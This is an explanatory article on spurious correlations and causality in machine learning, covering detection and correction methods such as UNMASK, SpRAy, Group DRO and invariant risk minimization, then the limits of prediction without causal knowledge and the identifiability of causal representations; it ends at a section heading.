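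UNMASK investigates such patterns in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never".
2. A program runs this code on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The program then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, such as pairs with "never" that are not contradictions. It keeps the pattern if the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often.
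4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. "She never eats meat" might become "She avoids all meat". The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The final measure is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label,

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

If Δp is clearly negative, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same dataset, MNLI, and found that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. In a separate task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, they found associated patterns but no evidence that the classifier relied on any of them.

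The fourth step may not isolate the effect of a single pattern. If an example contains several suspicious patterns, the language model tries to remove them all at once, so another pattern's effect can be attributed to a harmless one. A rewrite may also change the tone or length of a sentence, and the language model that checks the meaning can be wrong. UNMASK can find only patterns that a language model proposes and that can be expressed in a line of code, so it is better suited to words than to visual features such as the tint of a slide.

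### Clustering explanation maps

For images, researchers can look for unsuspected features with explanation maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to make these maps, starts with the network's output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. The shares assigned to the pixels add up to the original score.

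The map for a single image may look sensible because the image doesn't contain the spurious feature. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, therefore makes maps for thousands of images and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. If the maps in one group all highlight a copyright tag in the corner, the network is probably using the tag to classify those images.

Delzer and Bender found SpRAy much less dependable. It worked well on artificial images where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. On photographs of faces where the feature was the strength of a watermark, only 20% of the 30 images it put into one of the rare groups belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so the researchers drew the groups by hand, which was easier because they knew what they were looking for. SpRAy did sometimes find features they had not planned, as a detection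 method should. In Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue, though this made it a poor tool for labelling images by hospital.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can sacrifice a small group for a gain in a large one. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, instead looks for the model f whose worst group does best:

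minimise over f the maximum over groups g of the average loss of f in g.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out both objectives in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. In the first cow and camel example, ordinary training selected the background rule, which misclassified every cow on sand. The shape rule misclassified only 10% of the images in each group, so Group DRO would select the shape rule.

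In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high loss. A large network can still memorise the few cows on sand, which reduces that group's training loss to zero without the network learning to recognise cows. In the experiments that introduced Group DRO, the method had to be combined with strong limits on the size of the network's parameters, or training had to be stopped early.

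Group DRO also requires a group label for every training case, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. Just Train Twice is meant to avoid this requirement by training an ordinary model first, then giving extra weight to the cases it gets wrong. An ordinary classifier will misclassify many cows on sand, so its errors can stand in for group labels. But the errors may also include mislabelled images, and giving those extra weight would harm the final model.

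### Retraining the last layer

A neural network's last layer computes a weighted sum of features from the layers before it. Deep feature reweighting assumes that a biased network has learned both the shape of the animal and the background, but gives the background too much weight. Developers keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so minimising the average loss shifts weight towards shape.

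This takes little computing time and requires group labels only for the balanced set. It can't help if the earlier layers never learned the real feature, as happened in the experiments on simplicity bias. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If developers have eight photographs of camels on grass, they can use only eight from each group, or 32 in all. It is better to use photographs that the network was not trained on, because it may have memorised the others.

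UNMASK works well with this method because its patterns are lines of code that can automatically sort training examples into groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used such groups to retrain the last layer of a classifier that detects toxic online comments. Worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with groups based on human labels of the demographic identities mentioned in the comments.

### Invariant risk minimization

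Invariant risk minimization doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. Developers need training data from several known environments, such as hospitals or regions, in which the spurious association differs in strength. The method, from the 2019 paper that introduced the cow and camel example, looks for a representation Φ of the input for which one predictor, w, is the best possible in every environment. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the goal is to

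minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, provided that no other predictor v gives a lower Rₑ(v ∘ Φ) in any environment e.

Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ to the input and then w to the result. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of images in one region and 70% in another, and half of the images in each region show cows. An animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.95 in the first region and 0.7 in the second, so no single predictor based on the background is best in both. Shape predicts the label correctly in 90% of images in both regions, so it meets the condition. Because the condition is hard to enforce in a neural network, the 2019 paper replaced it with a penalty that grows if rescaling the predictions slightly would reduce the loss in any one environment.

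The method can fail if there are too few environments. With only one, the condition rules nothing out, and the method is the same as ordinary training. Even with two, different spurious features can compensate for each other. Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of images in the first region and 70% in the second, while the lighting matches it in 70% and 90%. If shape, background and lighting are independent given the label, then when background and lighting both point to a cow, the probability of a cow is

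0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.95

in both regions. When they disagree, it is 0.5 in both. A representation that counts how many of the two point to a cow therefore meets the condition, although both features are spurious. Adding this count to shape reduces the loss further, so invariant risk minimization prefers the combination to shape alone. In a third region where background and lighting each match the label in only 10% of images, the resulting classifier would be about 17% accurate, compared with 90% for shape alone.

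In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved that, in a simple linear model of the data, the method can keep spurious features unless there are more training environments than spurious features. They also proved that with more flexible representations, it can fail even with that many environments if the new data differ enough from the training data.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

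Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three newer methods on five image datasets. They made two versions of four of the datasets. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images from each rare group. They used the fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles (the sacs in which eggs develop), unchanged, and it had more exceptions.

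Two of the newer methods, including RR-ClArC, reduce a network's response to a direction in its internal activity that is linked to the spurious feature. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits images until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the classifier was responding to something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

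The table shows worst-group accuracy when methods that need group labels were given the correct labels. For the first four datasets, the results are for the version in which both classes had exceptions.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | No correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 2% | 5% | 50% | 54% | 88% |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 7% | 34% | 5% | 33% | 51% |
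| Blond hair (gender) | 38% | 36% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Camelyon17 (hospital) | 9% | 23% | 54% | 69% | 46% |
| Follicles (size) | 48% | 71% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Average of all nine versions | 22% | 36% | 48% | 61% | 63% |

Every method helped on average, but none did so reliably. In the other version of Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%, while Group DRO raised it to 76%.

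The comparison favours CFKD, which Bender helped to invent. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Delzer and Bender also tested last-layer retraining and Group DRO under unusually poor conditions, applying both to networks that in most cases had already memorised the training images, so little loss remained to correct. Last-layer retraining did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight, so the number of exceptions may matter as much as the choice of method.

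All the methods except CFKD need group labels, which may not be available in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to get labels from SpRAy but failed for four of the nine dataset versions. On the other version of Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 76% with correct labels to 39% with SpRAy's.

Choosing the settings for each method was just as difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If there are two such groups, a classifier that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right, so a search through 100 such classifiers would find about six with perfect scores by luck. This may explain why replacing the correct labels with SpRAy's changed some results a lot, even when SpRAy's labels were almost perfect. On one version of the squares, for example, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 54% with the correct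 labels and 75% with SpRAy's.

### Benchmarks where ordinary training did as well

Results on larger benchmarks have been less encouraging. DomainBed, from 2020, tests whether models trained on several sources of data work on a new one. Its creators, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, also co-wrote the paper on invariant risk minimization. Salaudeen and colleagues cite studies in which no correction method consistently beat ordinary training on DomainBed or on WILDS, a similar collection. Delzer and Bender also acknowledge that ordinary training has sometimes matched or beaten the leading corrections.

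These findings are compatible with the large gains in the table. Delzer and Bender built most of their datasets around one very strong spurious feature, gave most of the methods information about which images had it, and measured accuracy in the worst group. In DomainBed, developers know which source each image came from but not which features are spurious, and they usually measure average accuracy on the new source. Ordinary training is hard to beat on that measure if accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data rise together, even if the trained model fails on a large subset.

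Salaudeen and colleagues recommend testing new methods on the subsets they found. This would expose failures that don't show up in the average, but it could also overstate the benefit of the corrections. The search selected cases on which the better ordinary models did badly, so a model that makes different mistakes may score higher on them without being better overall. A fair test would also report accuracy on the cases that the search left out.

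## When is prediction enough, and when is causal knowledge needed?

Whether a model's reliance on an association needs correcting depends on how people will use the model. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program learned, correctly, that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment more than made up for the extra danger from asthma. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

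### An accurate prediction and a deadly decision

In an invented example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, which is correct as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. But if the hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthma patients will lose their intensive care, and 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 50.

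The model estimates P(death | asthma), which is 5%, but the hospital's decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%. Testing the model on more of the hospital's records would not reveal the problem, because doctors gave the patients with asthma in those records intensive care too. Asthma leads doctors to provide intensive care, which saves lives, so the care is a mediator and the association is not spurious in the strict sense.

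The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but it gives each feature a visible weight that an expert can change.

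Caruana and colleagues later used 9,847 of the patients to train a model that was easy to read and slightly more accurate than the alternatives they compared it with. Asthma again appeared protective in this model, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

Deleting the asthma feature would only partly fix the model. In the invented example, the model would then predict about the same risk for asthma patients as for everyone else, just under 10%, when their risk at home is 20%. An expert could raise the prediction by hand, but couldn't estimate the right number from the hospital's records if hardly any asthma patients went without intensive care.

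The model does not need to be corrected for other purposes. Caruana (2022) points out that the original is a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive.

### The case for prediction

A non-causal association can support good predictions if whatever produces it continues and nobody acts in a way that breaks it. Even Calude and Longo acknowledge that by about 1200 some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from past regularities, centuries before Newton explained them.

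People can often act on such predictions too. A farmer who brings in the hay when the barometer falls needs to know that a barn keeps hay dry, but doesn't need to know what causes storms.

Biases that would invalidate a causal study can improve predictions. Griffith and colleagues explain that confounding, reverse causation and sometimes collider bias can help if the people in the training data were selected in the same way as the people the model is later used on. For example, a model trained in London to predict COVID-19 test results could work well in the North East of England if both regions chose whom to test in the same way.

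The earlier example of health workers shows how large the benefit can be. Of the 1,900 people tested, 1,000 were severely ill, so guessing "severe" every time would be right about 53% of the time. Guessing "mild" for health workers and "severe" for everyone else would be right about 95% of the time. But among all 10,000 infected people, the same rule would be right only 18% of the time.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes and deaths in hospital. Some models used only features that were very likely to be causes of the outcome, while others used every available feature, including effects of the outcome. For diabetes, the causes included education and past smoking, and the effects included high blood pressure. The models were tested on familiar populations and on new ones, such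 as a different racial group. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate on both. Their accuracy also dropped no more on new populations than the causal models' accuracy did. Using invariant risk minimization and similar methods didn't change these results.

The causal models used far fewer features, only 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, also point out that some of the supposedly causal relationships were unstable, but many non-causal features had stable relationships with the outcome. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race counted as causes, but their relationship with income varied considerably between populations. This suggests that they were not causes or that unmeasured confounders affected the relationship. These points explain the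 result but don't much weaken its practical lesson, because developers working with such data would have the same trouble finding a complete set of causes.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the non-causal relationships do change. With one feature of each kind, their equation is

y = ax + sbr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is the non-causal one, and s is 1 in the training data. When they changed s to −1 in the test data, the model that used only x did better. A short calculation shows how large the change has to be. If x and r are independent, and r and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is 1 + s²b² for the model that uses only x and 1 + (1 − s)²b² for the model that uses both. The causal model is therefore better only if s is below ½, which means that the non-causal relationship has lost more than half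 its strength. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that causal features did best only after a strong shift.

### The "end of theory"

In *End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) went much further, claiming that huge databases were making the scientific method obsolete. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by their incoming links and translated languages without knowing them. He also praised the biologist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of new species, though he knew almost nothing about them except their DNA.

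Anderson was largely right about translation, which language models now do well without hand-written rules of grammar. Similarly, the AI system AlphaFold accurately predicts the structures of proteins, but it did not improve scientists' understanding of how proteins fold, according to research cited in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The conditions for prediction hold in both cases. For example, a protein doesn't fold differently because someone has predicted its structure.

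Links between web pages are a less dependable guide to quality. Google relied on links to rank pages, so website owners learned to buy and swap them to raise their rankings. This weakened the association between links and quality.

Anderson also wrote that Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, believed people can increasingly succeed without models. Calude and Longo report that Norvig denied saying this and disagreed with it. The physicist Sean Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, objected that understanding is itself one of the main aims of science. He also mentioned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that was expected to produce 10 petabytes of data per second but store only about 15 petabytes per year. An automatic system has to decide within moments which collisions to keep, and physicists can't design one without some theory of which collisions matter.

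The most serious objection to relying on prediction alone is that choosing an action requires knowing its effects. Calude and Longo describe a 1992 study of 56,000 students, which found that those who drank more had lower grades. This correlation is enough to predict grades if it persists. But a university that hopes to raise grades by restricting alcohol needs to know whether drinking lowers them or whether students drink because they are failing.

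Governments have faced the same question with more at stake. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was slower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited this finding in economic policy debates, although slow growth might have caused the debt. Other researchers later failed to replicate the result.

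### When someone changes the predictor

*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) observes that a model that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms assumes that nobody will intervene on those symptoms. Fever may be a good sign of flu, but if patients take paracetamol, their temperature falls and the model becomes less likely to diagnose flu, even though the drug does not affect the virus. A model based on causes of flu, such as contact with an infected person, would not make this mistake. The relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same under interventions on the features, provided that the model includes all those causes. It can still change if someone alters the mechanism itself, as a vaccine does by making contact less likely to cause flu.

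People may also change a predictor to get a better result from the model. Suppose a lender discovers that people who apply in the morning are more likely to repay, and begins to favour them. Once this becomes known, everyone will apply in the morning and the time of day will no longer predict anything. If the lender instead favours people who have paid off other debts, and paying off those debts makes repayment easier, applicants who do so to get a loan will become safer borrowers.

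### Do robust agents need causal models?

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and the theorem also covers classifiers, whose decisions are their predictions.

The environment in their theorem is a causal graph, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the highest possible expected utility. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a fixed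 value or swapping "yes" and "no". The agent knows which shift has occurred.

The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent scores one point for correctly guessing whether a pavement is wet, without seeing it. We tell the agent that someone has turned on a sprinkler with probability q, and has otherwise dried the pavement. The agent should guess "wet" if

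q × P(wet | do(sprinkler on)) > ½.

If a perfect agent switches from "dry" to "wet" when q reaches 0.625, the probability in the formula must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar series of guesses with the sprinkler off gives a second probability, and the difference between the two is the sprinkler's causal effect. We can therefore calculate this effect from the agent's guesses, even if the agent never stated it.

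For a perfect agent, this approach recovers the graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the utility. The intuition, according to the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that the agent has to know how the direct causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

An imperfect agent's decisions reveal only an approximate causal model. If the agent in the example may score up to 0.1 points below the best possible average, a switch at 0.625 shows only that the probability is between 0.72 and 0.88. When this shortfall, called regret, is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

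The most demanding assumption is that the shifts include interventions on every variable in the environment, even those the agent can't observe. The best decision must also depend on the environment, since an agent with one choice that is always best doesn't need to know anything else. The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as those in which a variable affects how widely outcomes vary but never their average. Being told which shift has occurred makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.

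The original theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence its utility by changing the environment. This is reasonable for diagnosis but not for a robot that moves objects around. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a similar result for agents that do change their environment.

This does not prove that present AI systems have causal models, because the theorem applies only to agents that already cope with all these shifts, and many systems don't. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested world models, which predict the results of actions so that an agent can plan. For most of them, planning success dropped sharply after even mild changes to what the agent saw. A system that copes with only a few shifts, like those in Nastl and Hardt's tasks, may be relying on stable associations.

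The theorem doesn't imply that more training would produce a causal model either. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn one if its training data don't determine the causal structure. Even for a perfectly robust agent, having "learned a causal model" means that someone could work out the model from its decisions, not that the agent uses anything like a causal graph to decide.

### When does inconclusive evidence justify action?

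People often have to decide before anyone has settled the causal question. For example, Griffith and colleagues note that while the evidence on ACE inhibitors and COVID-19 was inconclusive, guidelines continued to recommend the drugs because they benefit the heart and lungs.

A simple formula can help with such decisions. Let p be the probability that a causal claim is true, B the net benefit of acting on it if it is true, and C the net harm of acting on it if it is false. Acting has the higher expected value if p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

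p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that stopping ACE inhibitors would prevent one death per 1,000 patients if the drugs increase the risk from COVID-19, and cause four deaths per 1,000 if they don't. Patients should then stop only if the drugs are more than 80% likely to increase the risk.

In the pneumonia example, if intensive care explains the low death rate among asthma patients, continuing it saves 15 lives per 100 patients. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous, so suppose that unnecessary admission kills one patient in 100. Continuing the care is then the better choice if the probability that it explains the low death rate is above 1/16, or about 6%, so a doctor who merely suspects this should continue it. The same evidence can be much too weak to justify stopping a useful drug.

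The probability p is not a p-value, which doesn't account for hidden confounding. In practice p is often a guess, so it helps to calculate the threshold first and then check whether reasonable guesses fall on both sides of it.

The formula also leaves out the option of learning more before deciding. If p is 50% in the ACE inhibitor example, patients should keep taking the drugs. But a trial that settled the question would have a 50% chance of showing that stopping saves one life per 1,000 patients, so acting on its result would save half a life per 1,000 on average. That may easily justify a trial, if the result comes soon enough to use.

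### Population findings and individual decisions

Probabilities estimated from a population can guide decisions about individuals, despite the objection that they describe only the population. Suppose a drug adds a year to the lives of 60% of patients and takes a year from the lives of the other 40%. On average it adds 0.2 years. If nobody can tell in advance whom it will harm, taking it is the better bet for every patient, even though it will shorten many patients' lives. Ignoring the average wouldn't make the decision more personal, since a doctor who relies on experience is also generalising from other patients.

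But if a blood test could identify the patients whom the drug harms, it would be wrong to keep relying on the average. The objection is therefore a good reason to use any relevant information available about the individual, but it does not justify rejecting population findings when there is nothing better.

It has more force when a decision harms one person and benefits someone else. A patient who takes a drug accepts its risks to get its benefits. But a bank that rejects a loan applicant because similar people have defaulted protects itself and harms the applicant, even if this applicant would have repaid.

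The evidence needed to blame someone also depends on what will be done to them. When both actors in the theatre troupe fall ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%, which is more than enough to justify inspecting the kitchen. But if sacking an innocent cook is ten times as bad as keeping a careless one, the threshold for sacking is 10/11, or about 91%, so the manager should test the leftovers before sacking the cook.

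## Can the causal variables behind data be learned from the data?

Hospitals record asthma as a variable, so a doctor can ask whether it raises the risk of death. Causal graphs start from variables like this one, but a photograph records only the brightness of millions of pixels. The same pixel can show part of a cow in one picture and grass in the next, so a causal graph of pixels would be of little use.

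Causal representation learning tries to find the variables as well as the arrows between them. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the problem in terms of latent variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, such as the positions of a finger and a cube, which affect one another according to a causal graph. A mixing function g, such as a camera, turns them into the observed data:

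X = g(Z).

The task is to recover Z and its graph from X alone, without knowing g. In practice, researchers train an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, and hope that each number tracks one latent variable. The variables' names and units can't be learned from X, so recovering the variables up to order and scale counts as success.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

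Schölkopf and colleagues start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is its probability distribution given its direct causes. The principle holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. They infer from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in circumstances will usually affect only a few mechanisms.

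They illustrate the principle with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where altitude affects temperature. Suppose that in both countries 90% of high stations and 20% of low stations are cold, but that 30% of stations are high in one country and 60% in the other. The causal description, P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude), differs between the countries only in P(altitude). The reverse description, P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), differs in both parts. In the first country, 41% of stations are cold and 66% of cold stations are high, compared with 62% and 87% in the second.

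Under this hypothesis, a learning algorithm can look for a description of the data in which little changes, because that description is more likely to use the right variables. If a finger moves and a cube falls, for example, thousands of pixels change but only a few positions do. The hypothesis can fail when many things change at once, as the patients, the scanner and the labelling may when a diagnostic model is moved to another hospital.

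### The rotation argument

Without changes of this kind, the problem has no unique solution. Suppose the latent variables are independent and Gaussian, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Take any rotation R and define

Z′ = RZ and g′(z) = g(R⁻¹z).

Z′ is also Gaussian with a mean of 0, and its covariance matrix is R I Rᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It therefore has the same distribution as Z. The new mixing function undoes the rotation, so

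g′(Z′) = g(R⁻¹RZ) = g(Z) = X.

The two models produce identical data, which completes the proof.

For example, let Z₁ be the position of a ball in a picture and Z₂ its brightness. A rotation by 45 degrees gives Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and Z₂′ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2. No number of pictures can show which pair is the real one, and both pairs are equally good for prediction. But an intervention on Z₁′ alone would both move the ball and brighten it. Observational data can therefore leave the variables themselves undecided, as well as the arrows between them.

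The problem disappears if the mixing is linear and the latent variables are not Gaussian. For example, two independent variables that are each uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond. The rotated variables are no longer independent, because an extreme value of one forces the other to be near zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to separate mixed signals. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the data are the original signals.

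### Why independence is not enough

Images are not linear mixtures, and independence is far too weak a requirement to identify the variables behind nonlinear mixtures. Georges Darmois showed why with a construction in 1952. People's heights and weights are associated. If each person's weight is replaced with their weight percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is equally likely to take any value whatever the person's height, so height and percentile are independent. But weight is also independent of a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. Each pair contains all the original information, and independence gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

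Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen extended this result in 1999. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes one of their constructions, which transforms the latent variables into independent Gaussians, rotates them and then reverses the first transformation. The new variables have the same distribution as the original ones, even if it was not Gaussian, so assuming non-Gaussian latent variables, which works for linear mixtures, does not work for nonlinear ones.

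Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at neural networks. For any two or more independent latent variables Z with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(Z) the same distribution as Z but make every component of f(Z) depend on every component of Z almost everywhere. A method given only the data X cannot tell Z from f(Z), so if it separates the variables correctly in one case, it must mix them up in the other.

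They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate the latent variables. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true variables.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out success on particular kinds of data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally learn the right variables because of structure in real data. But their success then depends on an assumption about that structure, which the data can't confirm.

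### What makes recovery possible

Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that can rule out the wrong variables.

| Extra information | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on single variables | Someone holds one lamp at a fixed brightness | A wrong variable mixes the fixed lamp with others, so it keeps varying |
| Several environments | Pictures from different countries | Mechanisms change but the camera does not |
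| Time order | Successive frames of a video | Each variable depends on the past in its own way |
| Paired views | A picture and a sensor reading of the same scene | Only shared variables can explain what the two have in common |

A second environment can rule out the rotation in the ball example. If position has a variance of 4 there instead of 1, while brightness still has a variance of 1, the rotated variables have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Anyone who assumes that the latent variables are independent in every environment can therefore reject the rotated ones. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that a time stamp or a class label can play the same role as an environment, provided the latent variables are independent given that stamp or label.

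The environments must also have something in common. If the camera could change in any way between countries, the rotation problem would arise again in each country. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) stresses that changes across environments identify latent variables only if the model restricts which mechanisms and which aspects of the measurement may change.

### Two lamps and two pixels

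Interventions can recover latent variables that affect each other, as a small example shows. Two lamps light two pixels, and lamp 2 adjusts itself partly in response to lamp 1. With every brightness measured from its average,

Z₁ = e₁, Z₂ = 0.5Z₁ + e₂,

X₁ = 2Z₁ + Z₂, X₂ = Z₁ + 2Z₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian variables with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher sees only the pixels and knows that the mixing is linear, but doesn't know any of the numbers. Ordinary recordings reveal only the variances and covariance of the pixels, which many pairs of latent variables would fit.

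Now suppose that someone holds lamp 2 at its average brightness in one experiment and lamp 1 in another.

| Lamp held at 0 | Pixel values | Combination that stops varying | What it equals in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp 2 | X₁ = 2Z₁, X₂ = Z₁ | X₁ − 2X₂ | −3Z₂ |
| Lamp 1 | X₁ = Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₂ | 2X₁ − X₂ | 3Z₁ |

In each experiment, only one combination of the pixels (and its multiples) stops varying, and it must be the lamp that someone is holding still. The researcher has therefore recovered both lamps, up to scale and sign. When lamp 1 is held still, the variance of lamp 2 falls from 1.25 to 1, but when lamp 2 is held still, the variance of lamp 1 doesn't change, so the arrow runs from lamp 1 to lamp 2.

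These are hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes. A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism without cutting it off, and can reveal much less. Suppose someone instead adds one unit to each lamp in turn. Adding it to lamp 2 raises the pixels by 1 and 2. Adding it to lamp 1 also raises lamp 2 by half a unit, so the pixels rise by 2.5 and 2. The researcher could explain all these data with two unconnected variables,

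X₁ = 2.5e₁ + e₂, X₂ = 2e₁ + 2e₂.

This model has no arrow, and its second variable, e₂ = Z₂ − 0.5Z₁, is a mixture of the two lamps.

Even with hard interventions, the calculation assumes unlimited, noiseless data. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) assumes the graph and the intervention targets are known, and still treats estimating the variables from limited, noisy samples as a separate problem.

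### A theorem for general environments

Hard interventions on one variable at a time are rare outside the laboratory, and even in genomics many interventions are soft. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, proved that soft interventions can be enough to recover the whole graph, even if several variables change at once and nobody knows which ones. The theorem assumes that:

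- The data satisfy X = g(Z) exactly, without measurement noise. The function g is unknown but smooth and invertible, and it is the same in every environment.
- The causal graph has no cycles and is the same in every environment.
- Each latent variable equals a function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise. The function has third derivatives, and both it and the noise may change between environments.
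- The probability density of Z is positive everywhere and has third derivatives.
- The latent variables have no independence relations except those that the graph implies, a condition called faithfulness.
- The environments differ enough. At every value of Z, researchers could list the first, second and third derivatives of the log density that the graph allows to be nonzero. Enough environments must differ from a reference environment in linearly independent ways to cover every entry in the list. The same must hold for any subset of the latent variables that includes all its members' causes, direct and indirect.

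Given unlimited data, an algorithm that reproduces the distribution of X in every environment with as few links as possible will then recover the graph exactly, apart from the order of the variables. Each learned variable may still mix a true variable with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. A true variable with no effects may be mixed with any of its direct causes.

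The proof uses the fact that variables without effects leave a trace in the third derivatives. If Z₁ causes Z₂ and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, the log density is

−Z₁²/2 − (Z₂ − f(Z₁))²/2 + constant.

Its second derivative with respect to Z₂ is −1 everywhere, so the third derivative is zero. Its second derivative with respect to Z₁ is

−1 − f′(Z₁)² + (Z₂ − f(Z₁)) f″(Z₁),

which varies if f is curved. The algorithm finds a variable without effects, records its direct causes, sets it aside and repeats the process with the rest.

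The functions therefore can't be linear in every environment, so the theorem doesn't cover the two lamps. It also needs many environments. For a chain of n variables, each causing the next, Ng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 6n − 4, which is 8 for two variables and 56 for ten. Their simulations used three variables. The theorem improves on results that require researchers to know which environments share a target, but most of its assumptions are hard to check because they concern variables that nobody has observed.

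### How the methods perform when the answer is known

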